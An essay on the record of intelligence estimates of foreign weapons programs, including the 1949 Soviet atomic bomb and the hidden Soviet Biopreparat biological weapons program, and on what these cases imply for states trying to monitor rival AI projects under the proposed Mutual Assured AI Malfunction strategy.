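# Intelligence failures and surprises in assessing foreign weapons programs, and what they imply for tracking a rival's AI

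## How states assess foreign weapons programs, and why some AI strategies depend on it

A government that believes a rival is building a dangerous weapon must decide whether to protest, negotiate, build a weapon of its own or attack, even though it cannot inspect the program itself. Its intelligence service collects what it can, and analysts write a judgment of what the material means, called an estimate. The most formal American version is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the US intelligence agencies' joint view on one question and records any dissents. The agencies have produced NIEs since 1950.

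Most of the history concerns nuclear weapons, and the famous episodes are mostly errors. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than most American analysts expected, and later hid a biological weapons program, Biopreparat, behind civilian institutes. American intelligence failed to foresee India's nuclear tests in 1998, and in 2002 it wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Since 2025, some strategists have proposed that states spy on each other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage the dangerous ones. How well this would work depends on how accurately states can assess those projects.

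### Where the information comes from

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, sorts intelligence by how it is collected. Human intelligence comes from people, and according to ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*, overt collectors such as military attachés and debriefers gather most of it. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, and imagery intelligence from photographs and radar images. Measurement and signature intelligence covers physical traces; an older official text, *What is Intelligence*, gives the chemical composition of air and water samples as an example. Analysts also read whatever the rival publishes.

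How much these methods reveal depends heavily on what the rival is building. The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) considers a state that wants enough material each year for about ten first-generation bombs. To make plutonium, the state needs a reactor of about 250 megawatts, whose heat infrared sensors on satellites can detect. To make highly enriched uranium, it needs some 10,000 centrifuges, which fit into 10,000 square metres and draw around 300 kilowatts, much like any large commercial building. Finished weapons are even harder to find, since a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them and their radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres.

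Sampling also detects some kinds of plant much better than others. Extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel releases krypton-85, a gas that is very difficult to trap. A 1999 study for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the council reports, examined a million square kilometres of the Middle East and identified the areas with the roads, power lines and towns that a secret plant would need. A network of 26 air-sampling stations could detect a plutonium plant in 85 percent of those areas, but could detect a centrifuge plant, which might leak at most a gram of enriched uranium a year, in only 2 percent. Sampling soil and vegetation is generally less sensitive than sampling air. Wiping a wall inside a suspect building works very well, but inspectors need permission to enter. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) found that no state had deployed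 a robust detection system of this kind, partly because the countermeasures are simple.

People often provide the missing information. South Africa's secret program built six bombs and employed about 1,000 people over its life, never more than 300 at once. The council reasons that a single leak or defection from a workforce of that size could be enough to expose a program. That is possible, but intelligence services can't control when someone will leak or defect.

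### Four questions that an estimate may answer

A claim such as "they are building the bomb" combines several things a government might want to know: whether a program exists, how far along it is, whether the leadership means to finish it, and whether a test is about to happen. An intelligence service can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

The National Research Council rates the American record of detecting the existence of foreign nuclear weapons programs as good. It found that in every known case, US intelligence learned of the effort relatively early and well before the country had a working device. The finding necessarily leaves out any program that nobody ever discovered, and it covers only nuclear programs, which need conspicuous plants.

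Progress has been harder to judge. US analysts identified China's uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test. But in an April 1962 NIE, they judged that the plant probably could not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1965. In October 1964, China exploded a bomb made with uranium from Lanzhou.

A scholar writing for Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, says that knowing a country's technologies and materials is enough to estimate its ability to build a weapon, but whether it wants to build one, and how fast, may be unknown even to its own leaders. When analysts lack evidence of a rival's intentions, they can end up assuming it will do whatever it could do. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s seems to be an example. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, an insider's article from about 1969, Smith concedes that the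 estimates predicted too many Soviet intercontinental missiles for around 1961. The analysts had almost no hard information beyond one successful Soviet test in 1957. Smith thinks they relied mainly on American missile experts' opinions of how many missiles a country could manufacture in a given time.

A warning is notice that a particular event is coming, and it can fail even when the estimate behind it is sound. By 1972, US agencies knew that India could test a nuclear device at any time, but they did not detect the preparations for its May 1974 test. Warnings are also unusually hard to score. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts repeats the point that if analysts predict war and the attacker calls it off because surprise is lost, the successful warning looks like a mistake.

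### Misses and false alarms

An intelligence service can miss a weapons program that exists or raise a false alarm about one that doesn't. The psychologist Gary McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, explains why these errors are linked, using a theory that grew out of wartime radar. Evidence comes in degrees, but an alert is either given or not, so analysts must decide how strong the evidence has to be before they give one. Wherever they set that threshold, some real programs will fall below it and some innocent activity will rise above it.

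An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a service looks at 100 suspicious cases, 50 of which are real weapons programs. The error rates below come from *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), which uses them for people trying to recognise faces, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Threshold for an alert | Real programs found | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter | 42 | 8 | 8 |
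| Looser | 49 | 1 | 25 |

The looser threshold nearly eliminates misses but triples the false alarms. The analysts are equally good at telling programs from innocent activity in both rows. The standard measure of that skill is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations along a bell curve. This gives roughly 1 − (−1) = 2 for the tighter threshold and roughly 2 − 0 = 2 for the looser one.

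If we keep the 50 real programs and add 400 more innocent cases, the base rate, meaning the share of cases that are real programs, falls from a half to a tenth. The analysts judge exactly as before, but the tighter threshold now gives 72 false alarms and 42 correct ones. The looser threshold gives 225 false alarms and 49 correct ones, so fewer than one in five of its alerts is real. When events are rare, a useless forecaster can also look excellent. Betts's notes include the story of a British Foreign Office official, in service from 1903 to 1950, who said every year that there would be no war and was wrong only twice.

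*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes a cycle in which critics attack an agency for a miss, the agency lowers its threshold for raising an alarm, the resulting false alarms earn it a reputation for crying wolf, and it raises the threshold again. McClelland presents a similar shift as the likely link between two naval incidents. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet that the USS *Stark* had not treated as hostile fired two missiles into the ship, killing 37 sailors. In July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Two incidents are weak evidence, but laboratory experiments do show that people shift their thresholds when the consequences of misses and false alarms change. An agency needs better evidence or better analysis to reduce both errors at once.

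### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power will sit still while a rival makes a bid for AI dominance, because it would be in danger whether the rival kept control of a vastly superhuman AI or lost control of it. States will therefore deter such bids by threatening to sabotage the project, a condition the authors call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and regard as already the default. The first step is espionage, which is meant to reveal what the rival is building and what to hit. States could then escalate from covert tampering with training runs, through open cyberattacks on datacenters or their power plants, to missile strikes and wider hostilities. The authors expect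 espionage to be easy because, they write, one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough at most AI companies. They also call for inspection, so that states "need not rely on espionage alone" in deciding whether sabotage is justified. They suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, which would help states spare datacenters that merely run consumer services.

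On this account, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk. To judge that, the rival has to estimate the same things that nuclear estimates covered: whether a hidden project exists, how close it is to something dangerous, what its owners intend, and how long is left to act. If the rival missed a dangerous project, it would go ahead unopposed, while a false alarm would lead to an attack on a harmless datacenter. Because one rival's belief is enough, the risk of a mistaken attack depends for everyone on the state with the lowest threshold for acting. It is disputed whether intelligence could be accurate enough to support such a threat.

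### What the evidence can and cannot show

States have no track record of policing each other's AI in this way, so the evidence has to come from related areas, each with its own flaws.

Case histories are most useful for showing how an error happened, because declassified files let a historian trace a wrong date back to the assumption that produced it. They are a poor guide to how often errors happen, since people write up the disasters. McClelland notes that nobody credits a service for the countries it correctly judged to have no weapons, and Smith complained that senior readers judged the whole output by two or three estimates that had made an impression on them. Memory also alters the cases. In September 1962 an NIE discussed at length whether the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba. Robert Kennedy later wrote that the paper had ruled the missiles out "without reservation".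 According to Smith, its drafters never even wrote that the Soviets would "probably" not do so, though he admits the text left that impression. Secrecy makes these distortions harder to correct, and the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) lists it among the barriers that keep the agencies from learning from their own performance.

Counting assessments across many programs removes the bias towards disasters, and the intelligence services do much better by that measure. Miller (2022), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined nearly 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966 and found close to 80 percent of the testable ones correct. The Good Authority writer puts British and American proliferation estimates at well over 90 percent correct and continental European ones at about half. But these percentages depend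 on which judgments are counted. Smith once tried to compute a success rate for NIEs and gave up. He guessed that there were at least 25,000 judgments to check, most of them too easy to be worth scoring. Others predicted the consequences of events that never happened. And "probably" meant a chance of about 60 or 65 percent, so a single outcome could hardly refute it.

Smith then tried a shorter test, listing the most important new Soviet weapons and checking whether NIEs had forecast them. He concluded that in fifteen or twenty years no important system had appeared without a forecast. He was judging as an insider, as he partly admits, and his conclusion is generous. The jet bombers forecast for 1952 appeared in 1954. In an October 1953 NIE, analysts judged that the Soviets could develop an anti-aircraft missile of their own design by 1955, and the first missiles of a German-based design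 went into service around Moscow that same year.

An experiment can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true, because the researcher knows the right answers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. This is probably the cleanest evidence about the people who would read and write estimates of a rival's AI. But the experiment differs from the real task, in which analysts work together for months on secret material while the other side tries to deceive them.

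Only observing AI development provides evidence about AI itself, and it can test particular assumptions, such as the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that satellites can easily detect undeclared datacenters. But so far outsiders have mostly watched companies that want customers and announce their models. A covert state project would give them much less evidence.

Theory can show that moving the threshold for raising an alarm trades missed threats against false alarms, but it can't supply the actual error rates. Tetlock and Mellers draw curves on which the US agencies might sit, but call them purely speculative because nobody has kept the scores needed to place the agencies on one. Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay. That may well be right, but it doesn't establish how often failures happen. He also put most of the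 blame for the major failures on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. If that also holds for AI, better spying would fix only part of the problem.

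## The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, a plutonium weapon, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American analysts had known about the program for years. They knew which German scientists had joined it and which town near Moscow was making its uranium metal, and they had shipping papers for some of the supplies. But they got the date of the first bomb wrong, which is probably the best-known mistake in a mostly correct record of nuclear estimates.

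### The estimates of 1946 to 1949

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the analytical branch of the young CIA, was responsible for predicting the first Soviet bomb. In its first estimate, one paragraph in an October 1946 survey of Soviet weapons, ORE predicted a bomb "at some time between 1950 and 1953" and warned that such forecasts were "at best educated guesswork". *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, an agency history (Steury, 2005), finds that later estimates became more precise but less accurate.

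| Date of estimate | Made by | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | ORE | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | US atomic intelligence analysts | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | ORE | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | CIA, with four other agencies agreeing | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Joint committee of six agencies | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
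| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The last of these estimates went out five days before the explosion. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, ORE issued another paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, according to Burr's (2009) collection of declassified documents. By then the Air Force had hundreds of samples of Soviet fallout.

In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was even "remotely possible". The bomb came about ten months before that. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the agency's director, counted from this date when he told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the error came to "a few months". The committee's chairman then read out the most probable date, which was off by almost four years, and one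 senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Even the smaller error was serious, because an earliest date is supposed to be safe to plan around.

### How the analysts arrived at 1953

A plutonium-producing reactor holds uranium fuel in a moderator, either graphite or heavy water, which slows the neutrons so that a chain reaction can run and turn some of the uranium into plutonium. Many of the analysts tracking the Soviet effort had come from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, and they approached the problem as engineers. One of them, Lowenhaupt, describes in his memoir *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* the habit of working out the minimum time for a job and then judging the likely delay.

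The analysts based their earliest date for a Soviet bomb on the American timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had made only enough uranium metal for a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb in July 1945, two years and seven months later. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts called "the absolute lower limit".

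The first Soviet reactor started on Christmas Day 1946. At the American pace of two years and seven months from first reactor to first test, the Soviets would have tested a bomb in July 1949, one month before they actually did. Steury faults the analysts for relying on American experience, but it was a very good guide to the earliest date. The analysts had started counting six months too late. They had also treated the American pace as the worst case, and the Soviets matched it.

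The analysts' most probable date for a Soviet bomb seems to have slipped to 1953 mainly because of their assumptions about Soviet uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore containing 50 percent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 percent. The Americans and British had bought up foreign supplies through a joint trust, and from April 1946 they restricted exports of useful equipment. The analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys. In June 1947 they estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. They had no direct evidence of the deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were mining by 1946.

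The reasoning looks doubtful even on those figures. A shortage of ore limits how many bombs a country can build but delays the first one much less. Lowenhaupt puts the initial fuel load for two large American-style reactors at about 200 tons of uranium. That load would produce 40 to 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for several bombs, at the yields analysts considered reasonable in 1949 (200 to 400 grams per ton). The Soviets supposedly already had more than twice those 200 tons. They still had to purify the uranium and turn it into metal, and analysts believed this was going badly. The 1948 memorandum to Truman included a report that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress the previous summer. The same memorandum raised the estimate of Soviet ore reserves, and the CIA responded by predicting more bombs by 1955 without changing the date of the first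 one.

Opinions of Soviet industry were lower still. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years to build a bomb. The historian Vince Houghton (2014) describes the advice behind this estimate in *(W)Archives*. In May 1945 a DuPont official, recalling an ammonia plant the company had built in Moscow, told Groves that the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". A Union Carbide executive thought they would need at least ten years for a uranium enrichment plant if they lacked American know-how. But in June 1945 Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, estimated "at least four or five years" for a plutonium plant if they had the basic plans, which meant 1949 or 1950 at the earliest. Groves evidently gave more weight to the more dismissive advice.

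### What espionage contributed

The Soviets had several spies inside the Manhattan Project, the most famous of whom was the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Historians identified a fourth, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, and The Moscow Times (2019) reports that he passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. On the morning of the Soviet test, Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet program, telephoned an observer who had watched American tests in 1946. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* reports that he shouted, "Did it look like the American one?"

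Steury found that as late as July 1950, months after Fuchs's arrest, ORE's analysts did not believe the Soviets had gained anything from penetrating the American project. They thought the shortage of good ore had cancelled out whatever the spies and the captured German scientists had supplied.

Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they might have tested in 1950 or 1951, within the CIA's range but still two or three years before its most probable date. Espionage could therefore account for the whole ten-month error in the CIA's earliest date, but for only about half of the error in its most probable date. The Germans probably mattered less. The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Declassified Documents* (2019) quotes Pavel Oleynikov, a group leader at a Russian nuclear centre, who wrote that they sped up the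 work but that the Soviets could have built the bomb without them.

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence against the late date came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer there told the Americans in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Lowenhaupt's section recognised the significance, because the Germans had used calcium during the war to turn uranium oxide into metal.

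Its members then tried to rule out an innocent explanation. By mid-January 1947 they had confirmed that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of high-purity distilled calcium a month. American firms made only 3 to 5 tons a year for all non-atomic purposes. Frank Spedding, a uranium metallurgist in Iowa, explained that calcium used to make reactor fuel had to be distilled because traces of elements such as boron absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. He later analysed samples from Bitterfeld and found them pure enough for this use.

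The calcium went to Elektrostal, a steel town about 40 miles east of Moscow. A source with access to the Bitterfeld firm's records produced a document showing that three rail cars of it had left for the town on 26 July 1947. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* adds that the British had already learned of a ten-ton car of uranium ore travelling there from Czechoslovakia every ten days. Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for Germany's wartime project, had posted a letter from the town. A German physicist whom the Soviets had taken there for a job interview later fled west and described production to the Americans.

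Thirty tons of calcium a month could make about 60 tons of uranium metal. In their June 1947 summary, the analysts concluded from this that the Soviets seemed to be building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. They set this aside because a project of that size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore". Lowenhaupt writes that it didn't occur to them that the Soviets might know what they were doing and the ore estimate might be too low, which he calls hubris. The calcium and ore figures still conflicted in mid-1949, when the stock of distilled calcium was enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal and the ore estimate allowed for 850 tons, or 1,320 at most.

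The analysts also missed a clue to when the first Soviet reactor started. In February 1947 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld new and much more realistic limits on impurities. Lowenhaupt later realized that they had real measurements to work from because the reactor had just started. At the time, he and his colleagues attributed the change to a smaller experiment, so their estimate of the starting date was six months late.

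The agencies also misjudged the type of reactor. In July 1949 a State Department official, R. Gordon Arneson, explained the latest estimate in a cover note. He wrote that the agencies had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water program and "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The agencies kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because the Soviets appeared to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium, though Arneson acknowledged that they might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract. The Soviets were in fact using graphite. The purity limits on the calcium could have suggested this, since a heavy-water reactor can run on less pure fuel.

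None of this evidence showed directly how far the Soviets had got. An order for calcium is a much better guide to a program's scale than to its timing. Still, the evidence should have cast doubt on the ore figure, and therefore on the main reason for expecting a delay to 1953.

The late date also affected a plan for sabotage. In spring 1948 Eric Welsh, a British intelligence officer, proposed having his agent at Bitterfeld contaminate the calcium with boron. The Americans supplied a neutron-absorbing form of boron that the Soviets were unlikely to identify. But the plant stopped distilling calcium for a year, and the agent, afraid of being caught, refused to add enough boron to be effective. The operation was still on hold when the Soviets tested their bomb.

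### How the Air Force detected the test

The United States found out about the bomb through a detection program that did not depend on the estimates. Lewis Strauss joined the Atomic Energy Commission in April 1947 and asked a week later whether anyone could detect a foreign test, which nobody could. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford (1996), in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, write that both Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, then thought the Soviets were a decade away. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army Air Forces to build a detection system. Money was short, and a committee under Oppenheimer approved little research beyond air sampling, but regular sampling flights were running by the spring of 1949.

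The method relied on the debris that an atmospheric explosion leaves drifting on the wind. Weather aircraft carried filter papers to catch dust, and the crews changed the papers every three hours without knowing what they were for. Back at base, technicians measured each paper's radioactivity, and any reading above 50 counts a minute set off an alert. By September there had been 111 alerts, all with natural causes.

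Alert 112 came on 3 September, from a flight between Japan and Alaska. Northrup and Rock, who wrote an account of the detection for the CIA's classified journal, give the first filter paper's reading as 85 counts a minute. The threshold for an alert had been 100 until 1 August, so that reading would not have triggered one before then. A second paper from the same aircraft read 153, which was above both the old threshold and the new one.

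The technicians kept measuring how quickly the radioactivity on the papers faded. Radioactive substances decay at different rates, and the pattern pointed to fresh fission products, the fragments of split atoms. This puzzled the staff in Washington, because a chart from Friday's briefing gave 1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet test. They sent up more aircraft anyway, and by 16 September, 92 special flights between Guam and the North Pole and from California to the British Isles had collected more than 500 radioactive samples.

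Chemists at Tracerlab, a private contractor, and at Los Alamos analysed the debris independently. Because short-lived isotopes decay faster than long-lived ones, the ratio between them shows how long ago the atoms split. The results pointed to late August, and meteorologists reached the same conclusion by tracing the air masses backwards. The debris also showed that the bomb had used plutonium surrounded by natural uranium. The Navy had been collecting rainwater in Alaska, and plutonium from it later proved to have the composition expected from an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

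Hillenkoetter's first report to Truman, on 9 September, was cautious. The text, printed by Atomic Archive as *Report of Surveilance*, listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one possible cause of the radioactivity, alongside volcanic activity, gases from America's own plutonium plant and an accident at a Russian one. On 20 September a panel of scientists under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, endorsed the finding of a Soviet bomb. An ORE paper dated the same day repeated the estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September. Stalin had wanted to keep it secret and did not know that the Americans could detect it.

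### Why the date was wrong

In *The Principal Uncertainty*, Houghton (2013) blames the failure on how American intelligence was organised. During the war Groves controlled all American atomic intelligence, and his staff correctly found that Germany was far behind. After the war the government broke up that system. Several agencies collected information piecemeal, analysts worked in different offices, and their reassuring estimates made rebuilding the system seem less urgent. Houghton argues that other historians understate how badly American intelligence did because they assume nobody could have penetrated the Soviet Union.

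Reviewers of his later book were not persuaded. In *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues), Timothy McDonnell points out that the Americans became confident about Germany only after invading armies gave them access to its scientists and laboratories. No reorganisation could have provided that access in the Soviet case. Nancy Gallagher and Joshua Rovner put more weight on the exclusion of independent scientists after the war. Gallagher also argues that Groves and his allies maintained the late date for a Soviet bomb because it supported their preference for competing with the Soviets over cooperating with them. If so, centralising intelligence under Groves would have made things worse.

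The calcium evidence fits poorly with Houghton's account. Lowenhaupt's section moved intact from the Manhattan Project into the new intelligence organisation, and it gathered the evidence and then dismissed it in its own summary. By July 1949 six agencies were working through one committee, and they all agreed on the wrong date for the first Soviet bomb. Houghton's account better explains the paper of 20 September, which was evidently written without knowledge of what the Air Force had found. ORE had also produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet atomic program.

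Gallagher is right that several scientists and diplomats predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. But if Friedman and his co-authors describe Oppenheimer's 1947 view correctly, listening to him, the most prominent of the excluded scientists, might not have helped much.

Soviet secrecy explains much of what the Americans didn't know, including the start of the first reactor and the mines in the Urals. It doesn't explain why ORE settled on 1953, since analysts with so little information had good reason to keep a wide range of dates. Six days after Truman's announcement, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He meant the estimates of Soviet uranium ore, which rested on prewar geology. Those estimates seem to be the best explanation of the late date. Steury suggests that the analysts,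 most of them scientists, trusted geological data over reports from secret sources because it looked more solid.

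## Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its own program for most of two decades, largely inside institutes and factories that passed for civilian. Western intelligence services suspected the military part quite early, but they seem to have known little about the ostensibly civilian part until the director of one of the institutes defected in 1989. By contrast, American analysts knew the Soviet atomic bomb program existed before its first test in 1949, and fallout from the test corrected their mistaken estimate of its date within weeks.

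### A weapons program inside a civilian industry

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928. The United States gave up its own in November 1969, Britain proposed a treaty banning them, and Moscow agreed to negotiate after some resistance. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but allows work on vaccines and other defences.

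By then the Soviet leadership had already decided to expand the program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist well-connected in the Kremlin, argued that genetic engineering could produce better weapons than nature had. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that Soviet biology was backward and its leaders saw military funding as a way to catch up. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the weapons work. A 1974 edict promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the weapons work a real civilian program as cover.

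Biopreparat, which the party and government created in 1973, hid the Soviet biological weapons program. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, describes it as an industrial cover, with many of its sites making drugs and veterinary products for sale while the Ministry of Defence funded it and supplied most of its staff. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear Blindness*, puts genuine civilian work at little more than 15 percent of the activity at any site.

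Published figures for Biopreparat's size differ, partly because writers disagree about what to include. Davis counts 52 Biopreparat sites, including workshops and garages, with at least 50,000 employees, and adds 15,000 people at the Ministry of Defence's own laboratories. Smithson gives about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites for the entire program, of which Biopreparat had just under 40 sites and some 30,000 weapons workers. Most of the others worked for the military or for the Ministry of Agriculture, which developed diseases of crops and livestock. Nearly all these numbers come originally from former insiders on the civilian side, because the Russian military has kept its records closed.

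Security officers gave the staff different accounts of their work, depending on their clearance. According to slides from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the first account was that they were doing civilian research, and the second was that they were working on defence against germ weapons. Only people with the top clearance were officially told that the work was offensive. At Vector, the institute for viruses, that was 30 of 4,200 staff. Many others must have guessed. Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought that only an infant could have failed to see what the work was for.

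### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The first account reached the West that October through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, which reported thousands of deaths. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American documents. A CIA report of 15 October treated an accident at a biological weapons site as only one possible explanation. Analysts then went back to satellite photographs and intercepted signals from the spring. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The agencies had collected this material months earlier but did not look at it closely until the émigré rumours prompted them to.

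Moscow blamed tainted meat for the anthrax outbreak, but by March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency had four Soviet informants. The most important was a physician who had talked to doctors treating the patients. The symptoms he described did not match anthrax caught by eating or through a cut.

That month the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* presented the findings of an interagency panel. It described Compound 19 as "long" suspected of weapons research and found a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active program there. The State Department dissented, accepting that the accident involved weapons stocks but not that it proved current production. An Army paper of October 1981 reported that the committee's own working group thought it highly probable that the Soviets still held some anthrax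 for weapons, but called an active program only "possible".

Much of the argument depended on how much anthrax had escaped, because a defensive laboratory, which the treaty allows, might leak a gram but could hardly leak kilograms. The committee inferred from the number of victims that the amount was too large for peaceful work. The Army paper estimated the release at tens of kilograms, and the Defense Intelligence Agency later estimated it at up to ten kilograms.

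Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, doubted that there had been a leak. People had gone on dying for nearly two months, and the agencies supposed that some had breathed in spores while others had later eaten infected cattle. Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal disease that the second group should have had, so he distrusted the secondhand reports. In 1988 he called the Soviet account "completely plausible".

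He changed his mind after 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, admitted that a military accident was to blame and investigators could finally visit. Autopsy slides showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching downwind from the military site, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. Experiments from the 1950s had also shown that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness, so the agencies had not needed the infected cattle to explain the late deaths. The spores escaped because maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent at the anthrax plant.

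Even so, Meselson put the release at between a few milligrams and a gram, which would still be compatible with defensive research. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the figure. Smithson gives about 100 grams. The highest estimate is more than a million times the lowest. If Meselson's figure is right, the agencies were correct about the Soviet program, but their argument did not support that conclusion.

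By 1986, the Defense Intelligence Agency had publicly accused Moscow, in *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, of maintaining an offensive program in breach of the treaty and rapidly bringing biotechnology into it. American intelligence had therefore detected the program, and Koblentz (2009) considers its work on it "better than commonly understood". The agencies were broadly right about the program's purpose but greatly underestimated its size. Wampler and Blanton judge that even the Reagan administration's charges understated the problem.

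The accident may have made the program harder to see. It forced the Soviets to stop producing anthrax at Sverdlovsk, a military site the Americans were watching. They built a replacement plant, owned by Biopreparat, at Stepnogorsk, an isolated town in Kazakhstan.

### Why the civilian half stayed hidden

Satellites can find a plutonium reactor by its heat, but a fermenter growing anthrax sits indoors and looks much like one making medicines or beer. Smithson writes that such sites have "scant exterior visual signatures". Getting inside barely helps, because the same equipment serves civilian and military purposes. Outsiders may face the same difficulty with AI laboratories.

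Weapons tests also revealed little to foreign intelligence. The Soviets tested their weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, using animals from rodents to horses and monkeys. American weather planes had collected nuclear fallout off Japan in 1949, but a cloud of germs released on the island would presumably leave nothing for them to collect there. One test in 1971 caused a smallpox outbreak in the town of Aralsk, but the outbreak was local and the Soviet Union censored its newspapers.

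The quantities were small too. Even the largest estimate of the Sverdlovsk release comes to a few sacks of powder. The military also didn't need to store its whole wartime supply, since at least seven or eight plants were ready to make it on command. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have produced thousands of tons within a year of the order. Until then, these plants would have looked a lot like drug factories with spare capacity.

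Davis lays more of the blame on Western governments. After 1969 they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and lost the people who understood the subject, because they believed that only nuclear weapons mattered. Nixon's renunciation had left the impression that germ weapons were uncontrollable and did not work well, although the American ones had worked well. As late as 1979 a senior British official called the threat nebulous. The West must have missed some early clues because of this neglect. But neglect can't be the main explanation, since the subject got plenty of attention after Sverdlovsk and the civilian half of the program still stayed hidden for another ten years.

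Davis thinks the treaty also made people less watchful. It is harder to document that analysts could not believe a state would break a promise it had just made, though the sceptics over Sverdlovsk gave Moscow considerable benefit of the doubt. Soviet officials were less trusting. Their health minister complained that his August 1972 tour of former American weapons buildings was superficial, and the KGB kept telling weapons scientists that the Americans had a secret program.

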